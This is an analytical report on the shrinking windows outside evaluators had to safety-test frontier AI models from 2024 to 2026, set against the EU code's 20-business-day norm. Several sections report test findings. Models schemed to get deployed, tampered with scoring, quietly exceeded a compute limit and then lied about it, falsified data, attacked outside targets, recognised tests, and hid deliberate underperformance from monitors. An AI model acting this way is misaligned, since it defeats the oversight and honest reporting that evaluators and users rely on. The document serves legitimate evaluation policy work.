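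### o1-preview and o1-mini

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Both were reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI (2024) gave dates for METR's access in its system card, so this is the first testing period in the record that outsiders can measure precisely. METR's evaluation ended on 9 September, three days before the release.

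| Model | Access began | Calendar days to 9 September | Business days, including the first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o1-preview | 26 August | 14 | 10 |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 12 | 8 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 6 | 5 |

Even the longest of these windows was half the 20 business days in the EU's later code of practice. METR also had to divide its time between three models that all behaved differently from the ones its tools were designed for.

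In METR's standard harness, o1-preview did worse than models already public. It struggled to use tools and respond to errors, but it wrote sensible plans and was good at producing code in one attempt. METR therefore adapted the harness so that the o1 models advised other models instead of doing all the work themselves, and the system chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The changes had small and mixed effects on other models. If METR had stopped after its standard test, it would have greatly underestimated o1-preview.

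METR told OpenAI that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, because their reasoning and planning seemed strong, small changes to the harness had brought large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small share of o1-preview's failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations. METR expected that more computing time per task or a little fine-tuning would improve the results. It also gave the adapted o1-preview seven difficult AI research tasks, and the model made real progress on two of them. It performed somewhat worse than the best public model, but the API's speed made the comparison imprecise.

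A model can change substantially late in development. In OpenAI's own tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles, while the final version solved 43.0%. On professional-level puzzles, the figures were 2.5% and 7.3%. OpenAI still judged the cybersecurity risk to be low, but an evaluator with only the near-final version would have missed a sizeable improvement.

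Apollo Research tested the o1 models for scheming. In one experiment, it gave o1-preview a goal and let it discover, partway through the task, that its developers wanted something else. In one version, the model would be deployed only if it complied with the developers. In another, it was already deployed with little oversight. Sometimes o1-preview went along with the developers during testing and wrote that it was doing so to be deployed and pursue its own goal later. Apollo concluded that o1-preview was capable of simple scheming of a kind that tends to be visible in what the model writes. Its researchers did not believe this could lead to catastrophe, but they called that a subjective judgement and said their tests could not definitively rule it out. OpenAI's summary of this work gives no dates for Apollo's access.

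Evaluators' access has since become deeper in some respects. In 2025, besides providing helpful-only models, OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought directly. METR used software to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. ARC Evals does not appear to have had anything like this checklist for GPT-4. An evaluator could therefore learn some things in a week with GPT-5 that it could not have learned in a much longer period with GPT-4.

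### The first joint government tests

Governments also began to get firmer access in 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, signed formal agreements in August, according to Longterm Wiki. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation of a pre-release version of o1, the full model that followed o1-preview.

The institutes called their findings preliminary and their assessment partial. They warned that an updated version of o1 might produce different results, and that nobody should take the findings as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. miclchen's list has no entry for the joint test, so it is hard to say how their window compared with METR's in September.

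## 2025: reports of rushed testing and a written norm of 20 business days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. That July, the European Commission published a code of practice under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most advanced models. Almost every documented testing period that year was shorter, but the periods did not shrink steadily. METR had at least twice as long to test o3, the main model in the Financial Times story, as it had to test GPT-4.5 two months earlier.

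### The Financial Times report

The newspaper spoke to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They said evaluators now had "just days" for tests that used to take several months, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One person who knew about the testing of o3, which OpenAI released five days after the story, said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The same person called the new schedule reckless, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

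The sources blamed competition. The Decoder and City AM name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. Windows Central adds DeepSeek, whose models it says beat OpenAI's latest reasoning model on many tests at a fraction of the cost. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) also describes a race to release new models. OpenAI does not confirm the motive in any of these accounts. Staff may well know why a deadline moved, but an outside tester would mostly be guessing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and added that "they're all in a rush".

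There were also complaints about the kind of testing. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons. These can involve fine-tuning a model on custom data, with help from outside experts, to see how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this fine-tuning only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task and none for any newer model.

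City AM went further, writing that some researchers said OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI did still evaluate the biological and chemical abilities of o3 and o4-mini, according to their system card (OpenAI, 2025), and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model reached the "High" level. The narrower complaint about fine-tuning is more serious, because a model that is below a threshold at release might cross it after further training.

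A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. That may have been true of o3, but it was not true of o1-preview, whose final version was clearly better at solving hacking puzzles than a near-final one.

OpenAI defended the shorter schedule by saying it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard for procedures such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Automation can justify a shorter schedule for tests that software can run and grade. It helps much less with finding out why a model failed or deciding whether a disputed run counts, which were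 already among the slowest parts of an evaluation.

Comparing six months with a few days is a little misleading, because the first figure is the length of GPT-4's whole testing programme and the second is the time particular testers had with later models. Short windows also weren't new, since METR had six days with o1-preview.

An anonymous person familiar with GPT-4's evaluation said that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into the process, according to Windows Central. This supports longer testing, and it is rare evidence of when testers made their discoveries. If the account is right, testers working at the same pace would have missed those capabilities in any window documented in 2025. But evaluators in 2025 had tests that did not exist in 2022, so they could probably have found the same capabilities sooner.

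### METR's three weeks with o3

METR evaluated o3 and o4-mini in "only three weeks", according to its report as quoted by miclchen. The 15 days OpenAI gave are probably the same three weeks counted in business days.

METR ran earlier checkpoints of both models on its task suite and estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from past trends. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts, and far more often on some tasks. On a task to speed up code for graphics chips, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they would record an implausibly short running time. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have taken those five attempts for excellent work, but METR scored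 successful cheating as zero.

METR tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only in simple harnesses, and it expected better performance with more elicitation, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The hour and a half is therefore better read as a low estimate of what o3 could do. It's hard to say how low, though changes to the harness had made a large difference with o1-preview.

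More time would not have solved every problem with the o3 evaluation. METR saw no signs of sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) in o3's outputs, but it might not be visible there. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought testing a fully trained model could support only limited claims about safety, and TechCrunch quotes it as saying that such testing "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". METR's evaluation of GPT-5 four months later also took three weeks, but METR could read that model's reasoning, which gave it a better way to look for sandbagging.

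It's unclear how METR's 15 days fit with the Financial Times's "just days". Outside assessors received early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates, so a tester could have had weeks with the checkpoints and only a few days with the final versions. Or other testers may have had less time than METR. Apollo Research, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute all had early access, but OpenAI's account of their work doesn't say for how long. In one of Apollo's tests, the model had a budget of 100 computing credits and instructions not to change it. It raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept to the original. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's account how long Apollo needed to find this.

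### The documented windows of 2025

Most of the figures below come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. The Claude Sonnet 4 entry comes from Charnock and colleagues. The last column converts each figure to weekdays, ignoring public holidays, to compare it with the norm of 20 business days.

| Model and month of release | Evaluator | Reported length | What the figure measures | Weekdays |
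|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February | METR | 7 days | Access, to an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | METR | About a week | Working time | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Working time | 15 (10 or 11 if OpenAI meant calendar days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May | Outside evaluators | One week | Access | 5 |
| GPT-5, August | METR | Three weeks | Working time | 15 to 17 |
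| GPT-5, August | METR | Four weeks | First access to release | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | UK institute and Apollo | Less than a week | Access | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | METR | Two weeks | Working time | 9, from first checkpoint to preliminary report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | UK institute | 8 days | Working time | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | CAISI | One week | Access | 5 |

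METR says it got the GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before release, which fits the 7 days in the system card. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker evidence of how long METR had before release. METR wrote that it had done "most of the work" in one week, but this doesn't show how much of that week came before the launch, and METR published the report in April, well after the model's release.

The UK institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, a week before launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". The institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November. Anthropic's figure of "8 days" for this testing probably means calendar days, because eight business days would have lasted until 24 November, the day of the launch. CAISI had a week with the same model, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

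These windows are short, but they did not shrink steadily. METR had about a week with each of the two models in February, three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Charnock and colleagues also note that some recent evaluations had been longer, though evaluators still tended to get days rather than weeks.

Testing time varied more clearly by company than by month. Every figure for an Anthropic model is about a week, while OpenAI's range from one week to four. These figures are not enough to conclude that OpenAI was more generous, because all of its figures come from METR's work, while most of Anthropic's come from other organisations. In February, when METR tested a model from each company, it reported about a week for both.

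GPT-5's testing window was long partly because OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints. It also gave them a selection of its own test results and, in some cases, models with fewer safeguards. Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks testing GPT-5, with more than 70 experts. The table leaves out this testing because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and not an independent evaluator.

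### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market.

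The provision on time, in Appendix 3.4 of that chapter, reads "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods, as quoted by miclchen. The word "most" allows exceptions, since some methods take less time and others need more. Charnock and colleagues write in one place that 20 days is appropriate under the Code and in another that the Code requires it. The quoted sentence supports the first reading, which is weaker, although a signatory that allowed five days for an ordinary evaluation would presumably need a reason.

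The sentence also doesn't specify whether evaluators must have access to the model for all 20 days, or whether the period includes time to prepare tests and write up results. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as 20 days of access, which is the more demanding reading.

This provision covers only some tests. Appendix 3 applies to evaluations in the full risk assessment that signatories agree to carry out at least before they place a model on the market. Signatories also agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training. The European Commission exempts these from Appendix 3 and gives automated tests as an example. Companies don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the model, so a minor update may need much less new work.

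Appendix 3.5 covers independent evaluators. It requires signatories to use them, with two exemptions described in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki:

- The company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, partly on the basis of similar benchmark results.
- The company cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator.

Both exemptions could be wide. The scope of the first depends largely on how strictly the Commission interprets "similarly safe", because successive versions of a model often perform similarly. The second could excuse companies from outside testing altogether if evaluators are scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

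The Code is voluntary, but according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a company that doesn't sign still has to show that its own measures comply with the AI Act. The norm of 20 business days therefore has some legal weight but is not a legal minimum. The figure could change, because the Code's drafters recommended that the Commission review the Code regularly, for example every two years.

### AEF-1 and the origin of the number

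The AI Evaluator Forum used the same figure for a narrower set of cases in its voluntary standard, AEF-1. In the passage quoted by miclchen, it wrote that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation of "substantially novel systems". This is a claim about how long the work takes, and it allows for exceptions even among new systems and doesn't cover routine updates. A developer could describe a model as a modest improvement on the last one, and the evaluator might discover only during testing that it was substantially novel.

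Besides time, AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing, according to Charnock and colleagues. Where relevant, it recommends giving evaluators the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), information about training, the developer's own test results and any known weaknesses. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

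It is unclear why both documents use 20 business days. The recitals of the EU's chapter, which set out its general principles, do not mention a number of days, and Charnock and colleagues adopt the figure without deriving it. Both documents date from 2025, and one may have taken the figure from the other, in which case their agreement is not much evidence that 20 is the right number.

The figure is plausible given how long the work takes. Even a quick reading of all METR's transcripts for one model would take one person nearly four weeks. But four people could do it in a week, and a norm stated in days doesn't account for team size. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so that more days mean more expert hours. That may not hold for a small nonprofit that tests several companies' models at once.

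### Access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each adding to the one before, to make the Code's requirement for "appropriate" access more concrete.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including helpful-only versions and the chain of thought | Basic facts, such as the system prompt and the topics left out of training | At least 20 business days |
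| AL2 | Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | The developer's test methods and detailed settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal states | Full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest the first level for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, the second for large jumps in ability, and the third for cases such as when a launch depends on the result. Even the lowest level assumes 20 business days, so most of the testing windows in 2025 would be too short to meet it.

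Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", meaning accepted practice among developers. That label is a little odd for testing time, because they found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and they report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. AL1 describes the testing time the Code calls for, which companies had rarely given. They acknowledge that they had to rely on public information, so some companies may have given more time than they disclosed.

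Charnock and colleagues think deeper access to a model could partly make up for a short testing window. For example, to measure how often a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question, an evaluator with ordinary access has to ask the question many times and count. If the evaluator can see the probability that the model assigns to each option, they can get a precise estimate from far fewer attempts. But some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off), are very hard to find without looking inside the model, even with plenty of time and information. And an evaluator with only a week may not have time to read long documents about the model's training.

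They also discuss the drawbacks of longer windows. The developer's staff have to oversee the evaluators for longer, the launch may be delayed, and the model may change so much in four weeks that the results no longer describe what the company releases. But with more time, an evaluator may find an ability that a quick test missed, or rerun a faulty test that made the model look more dangerous than it was. Developers have their own reasons to want such faulty results corrected.

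### The industry's more flexible view

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier AI developers, published its account of outside assessment in August 2025, a month after the Code. The Forum wrote that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, depending on the model, its intended use and the risk, but it did not specify a number of days.

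The forum describes three uses of outside assessment. An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with independent methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. The forum thinks outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a dangerous level of ability, or when the developer relies on new kinds of safeguards. It thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model well below that level.

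Some evaluation tasks do not obviously need 20 business days with the model. An assessor who reviews whether a set of biology questions measures real obstacles to building a weapon mostly needs documents, and can do the job before the model is finished. Repeating one surprising result might take a few days.

A flexible approach is harder to defend for open-ended testing like METR's and Apollo's. The forum says these assessments often take substantial time but are most valuable on a model that is close to release or already released. Unless the developer delays the launch until evaluators have finished, they have to either start early on a model that will change or start late and hurry.

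Flexibility also requires someone, usually the developer, to judge how dangerous a model is before outsiders have tested it. This works well enough when models improve predictably. But o3 exceeded METR's projections, and a developer that had set the testing window by extrapolating from earlier models might have made it too short. A fixed minimum avoids this problem, though it will sometimes waste time on unremarkable models.

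### Comparing the windows with the norm

The Code appeared in July 2025, so the earlier testing windows could not have breached it, but they can be compared with its norm of 20 business days. METR's week with GPT-4.5 was a quarter of that, as were the weeks reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini lasted three quarters of the norm by METR's count, or just over half if OpenAI meant calendar days. The GPT-5 window reached the full 20 business days only if it runs until the day before release. Counting only METR's working time, it reached 75 to 85% of the norm.

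Testing periods in autumn fell well short of AEF-1's norm of 20 business days. The UK institute and Apollo had at most a quarter of that time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, CAISI had a quarter and the UK institute 30%, assuming calendar days. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took 45% of it, counting from the first checkpoint to the preliminary report. OpenAI could perhaps argue that a coding model built on GPT-5.1 was not substantially novel, in which case the norm would not apply.

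None of the documented testing periods that began in the autumn of 2025 lasted half as long as the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic or OpenAI broke the Code. A company might rely on an exemption, reuse parts of an earlier assessment or argue that a particular test needed less time, and outsiders can't easily check which of these it did. The figures also cover only the outside evaluators whose testing time somebody disclosed.

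## January to September 2026: windows of a few days for stronger models

The UK AI Security Institute had six weekdays to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It had three working days for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed at the top cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework. Every known testing period for these models was less than a third of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

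### Claude Opus 4.6

The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had "a one-week window", according to miclchen, who worked from Anthropic's system card. Three days leave almost no time to develop new tests and software, but the UK institute had tested the previous version that winter and could presumably reuse its existing ones.

Apollo received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January, ten days before the release. Those ten days include eight weekdays, but miclchen adds that Apollo has indicated its testing time was shorter. Apollo concluded that it needed further experiments, expected them to take significant time to develop, and "decided to not provide any formal assessment" of the model.

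Apollo already had tests it could reuse, having run 26 evaluations on GPT-5 the summer before. A likely reason for wanting new ones is test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model recognises Apollo's scenarios as tests, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo later gave test awareness as a reason to doubt its own results for GPT-6 Astra. To avoid the problem, researchers have to write a scenario, read the transcripts for signs that the model suspects a test, and revise the scenario until those signs disappear. A few extra days might not have been enough for this.

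Because of Apollo's decision, the public had no formal judgement from Apollo about whether Opus 4.6 schemed or deceived, and Anthropic released the model without one. The decision is not evidence that the model was unsafe. Apollo could have run its existing tests and published the results with a warning, as it did for Astra. That would have given readers some numbers, but they might have remembered a low rate of misbehaviour and forgotten the warning.

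### GPT-6 Astra

Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. A capable model can work on one task for a day or more, and an evaluator can't shorten that by running more copies. An evaluator with three days could run this test once, but would have little time to repeat it if the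 set-up turned out to be faulty, as it did here.

#### SecureBio's four business days

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the biology evaluation, according to NPR, which cites SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received "4 business days (6 calendar days)". In the same disclosure, SecureBio cited AEF-1's figure of 20 business days, five times what it received.

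NPR does not report what SecureBio dropped. The assessment still covered all the main kinds of test: biological knowledge, longer tasks with tools, refusals and manual questioning. OpenAI supplied a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, more than SecureBio describes having for GPT-5.5. So SecureBio probably saved time within each kind of test.

Two details in OpenAI's summary support this guess. First, it gives no results for SecureBio's molecular biology test or its laboratory robot task, both of which SecureBio had used on GPT-5.5. Second, it compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on six tasks from ReproBAIT, which tests whether a model can rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Sol reached 69% of the published performance on those six, but SecureBio had earlier reported an average of 82% for Sol, so the six tasks may be a smaller selection than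 before. However, OpenAI may have left some results out of its summary, and SecureBio may have changed the test for other reasons.

The main results, as OpenAI reports them, were:

| Test | Version of Astra | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Bio (rare specialist knowledge) | Ordinary | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Human pathogens | Ordinary | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| ReproBAIT, six tasks | Helpful-only | 83% | 69% |
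| Getting past DNA screening (score out of 1) | Helpful-only | 0.728 | 0.726 |
| Harmful requests refused | With safeguards | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Harmless requests answered | With safeguards | 95.3% | 99% |

Astra also got the highest score SecureBio had seen on the Virology Capabilities Test, 57.8%. OpenAI runs the same questions itself, which makes SecureBio's result less informative. OpenAI reported 55.8% when it counted refusals as failures and 63.1% when it counted them as successes, while SecureBio excluded refused questions. A four-day window is more valuable for tests that the developer can't run.

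The DNA screening test would have benefited from more time. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous, and the test measures whether a model can design sequences that get past this check. Astra's average score was close to Sol's, but Astra gave the first answer ever to receive full marks for both the strategy and its success. SecureBio's experts saw possible problems with the method's efficiency and reliability, and were uncertain whether it would work in practice. Another week might have let them reduce this uncertainty, but resolving it could require laboratory work that would take more than 20 business days.

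The drop of six percentage points on World-Class Bio is also odd for a stronger model. Astra may know less in these fields, it may have refused a different set of questions, or SecureBio may not have found the settings under which the model performs best. Telling these explanations apart takes trial and error, which a short testing window tends to leave little time for.

#### Apollo's three days

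Apollo had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. On two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's chain of thought. It used six test environments designed to bring out deception and sabotage.

One was a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, in which the tested model could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. In some of the runs where it falsified labels, Astra later repeated the false claim to a human or withheld a correction. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

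These samples are very large for three days of work, and they let Apollo measure Astra's rate of falsification in this scenario quite precisely. Apollo was much less sure what the rate meant. At a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison with Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to that model's chain of thought. Apollo believed that, with so much test awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

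OpenAI printed this warning in the system card alongside its view that Astra was better aligned than Sol. OpenAI had other evidence for that view, including a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Outside evaluators didn't have access to this kind of data by default, and Apollo could neither confirm nor undermine OpenAI's conclusion in three days.

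#### The tests the UK institute could not finish

The UK institute built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by writing malicious code for a public project or inventing identities to deceive its developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

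So an evaluator with limited time can still find something important. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute couldn't tell how much this explained the attacks. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card, so OpenAI didn't have the results needed to interpret the finding before launch.

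The institute also studied monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra could solve much harder maths problems than Sol without writing out any reasoning, with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes compared with Sol's 3.6. It also followed instructions about how its chain of thought should look more often, in 93% of samples compared with Sol's 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it was doing, but the institute did not complete its tests of whether Astra could use them to evade a monitor during a long task with tools. It said that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis, and it made no claim about Astra's monitorability overall. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the institute's testing window.

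OpenAI itself tested whether it could catch deliberate underperformance. When it told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret, though it had seen the model do this only when instructed to.

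This matters especially when testing windows are short. In 2025, access to GPT-5's chain of thought helped METR decide within three weeks that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. With Astra, the same access gives an evaluator less assurance, so it does less to make up for a short window.

### The disclosed windows of 2026

| Model and month of release | Evaluator | Reported length | What the figure measures | Weekdays |
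|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK institute | 3 working days | Access or working time | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | CAISI | One week | Access | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Apollo | 24 January to 5 February | First access to release | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | 8 days | Access | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | SecureBio | 4 business days | Access | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Apollo | 3 days | Working time | 3 at most |

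The clearest comparisons are between successive models that one evaluator tested for the same developer. The UK institute had six weekdays to test Opus 4.5 and three to test Opus 4.6. SecureBio went from six weekdays with GPT-5.5 to four with Astra, while CAISI had a week both times. No evaluator in this small sample clearly gained time.

Neither METR nor SecureBio says in its summary how much time it had to test GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not say how much time the security company Irregular had to test Astra's cyberattack skills, or how much time the four private firms had to look for jailbreaks.

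Much less is known about other developers. miclchen's list has no entries for xAI or Meta, and its only Google entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024. A model missing from the list may have had a long window, a short one or none. The list also stops in April 2026, before the release of models such as Claude Fable 5. The 2026 figures cover only Anthropic in February and OpenAI in April and September, so they can't support a claim about the whole industry.

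### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations before making it generally available. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that the rollout would take several weeks and that at first only users whom the White House had specifically approved could get access. This commentator's account suggests that the US government wanted the restriction. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI presents the preview as its own test of whether the safeguards limit misuse and whether legitimate users can still work normally.

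A preview like this could give evaluators more time to test the finished product with its filters on, while the developer can still act on their findings before everyone has access.

SecureBio used the preview to test Sol's biology safeguards, and the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its safeguard testing had already been more intensive than for any earlier release, so SecureBio's test caught a weakness that remained after that work. OpenAI cites SecureBio's observation that responses which aren't refusals vary substantially in risk, so the remaining 34% weren't all dangerous answers.

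It's unclear whether the preview gave anyone more time to test the model's capabilities. SecureBio describes its capability tests as pre-release work, and neither SecureBio nor METR says in its summary that it continued such tests during the preview. A preview also comes too late for some purposes, because the approved organisations were already using the model and OpenAI's staff had been using it for longer.

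If thezvi's account is right, the episode still shows what governments can do, since for several weeks the White House could decide who used an unreleased American model. Five months earlier, the US government's testing centre had one week with Opus 4.6. The difference probably reflects what officials asked for as much as what companies would have accepted.

### Notice and bargaining power

Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, gave NPR a figure of 10 to 14 days' notice of a release, which limits how long many evaluations can last. That is six to ten weekdays, so an evaluator who started testing on the day they heard about the release would have at most half of the 20 business days in the Code and AEF-1, and setting up takes some of that time. Kasten expects the shortage of time to get worse. His figure is a general impression rather than a count of cases, but all the windows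 above could have followed from two weeks' notice or less.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators' work is so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". In his view, the companies can almost dictate terms, and evaluators can only decide which ones to accept. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

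If an evaluator loses access, it can't test models before release and may lose other benefits too, while the developer can still release its model, perhaps with a less detailed system card. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. If an evaluator insisted on 20 business days, the developer could turn to a less demanding one.

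Kokotajlo probably overstates it a little when he says "all". NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and few could replace SecureBio on biology or Apollo on deception. A developer that wants a respected evaluator's name in its system card has some reason to accommodate them. Evaluators can also embarrass a developer without breaking any agreement. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6, and Anthropic recorded this in its system card. SecureBio has committed to disclosing how long it had access and how insufficient access likely affected its judgement of risk, and it published the difference between the time it was promised and the time it got.

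But none of this got the evaluators more time. No one has reported that Apollo's refusal delayed Opus 4.6, and seven months later Apollo had three days with Astra. Evaluators seem to have very little control over the length of a short window, though they have a good deal over what they say about it. This isn't limited to small nonprofits, since the UK institute has government backing and got three working days.

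### The developers' reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely explain why a particular window was short. Their documents and public statements suggest several reasons, some of which justify a window of a few days better than others.

Security is the most serious reason for short windows for a model like Astra. Testing a model's cyber abilities can cause real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints, tightened controls on who could use them, and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It paused any internal work that didn't comply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions stricter isolation during development. OpenAI presents these steps as protection for the model and the public, not as a reason for short windows, but they must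 have made outside access harder to arrange.

This is a good reason to prepare access carefully, but a weaker reason to end it after four days, because most of the work of clearing people and building a safe environment comes at the start. Longer access does increase the chance of a leak or an accident. But a model that is dangerous to test for four weeks is presumably also dangerous to release, and far more people got access to the public version of Astra than work at SecureBio.

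Developers also change their models until late in the process. Apollo got two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 within three days, and SecureBio got several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. If outsiders test only the version that will launch, they can't start until that version exists. OpenAI could avoid this delay by providing an early version first and the final one for a last check, as it did with GPT-5.

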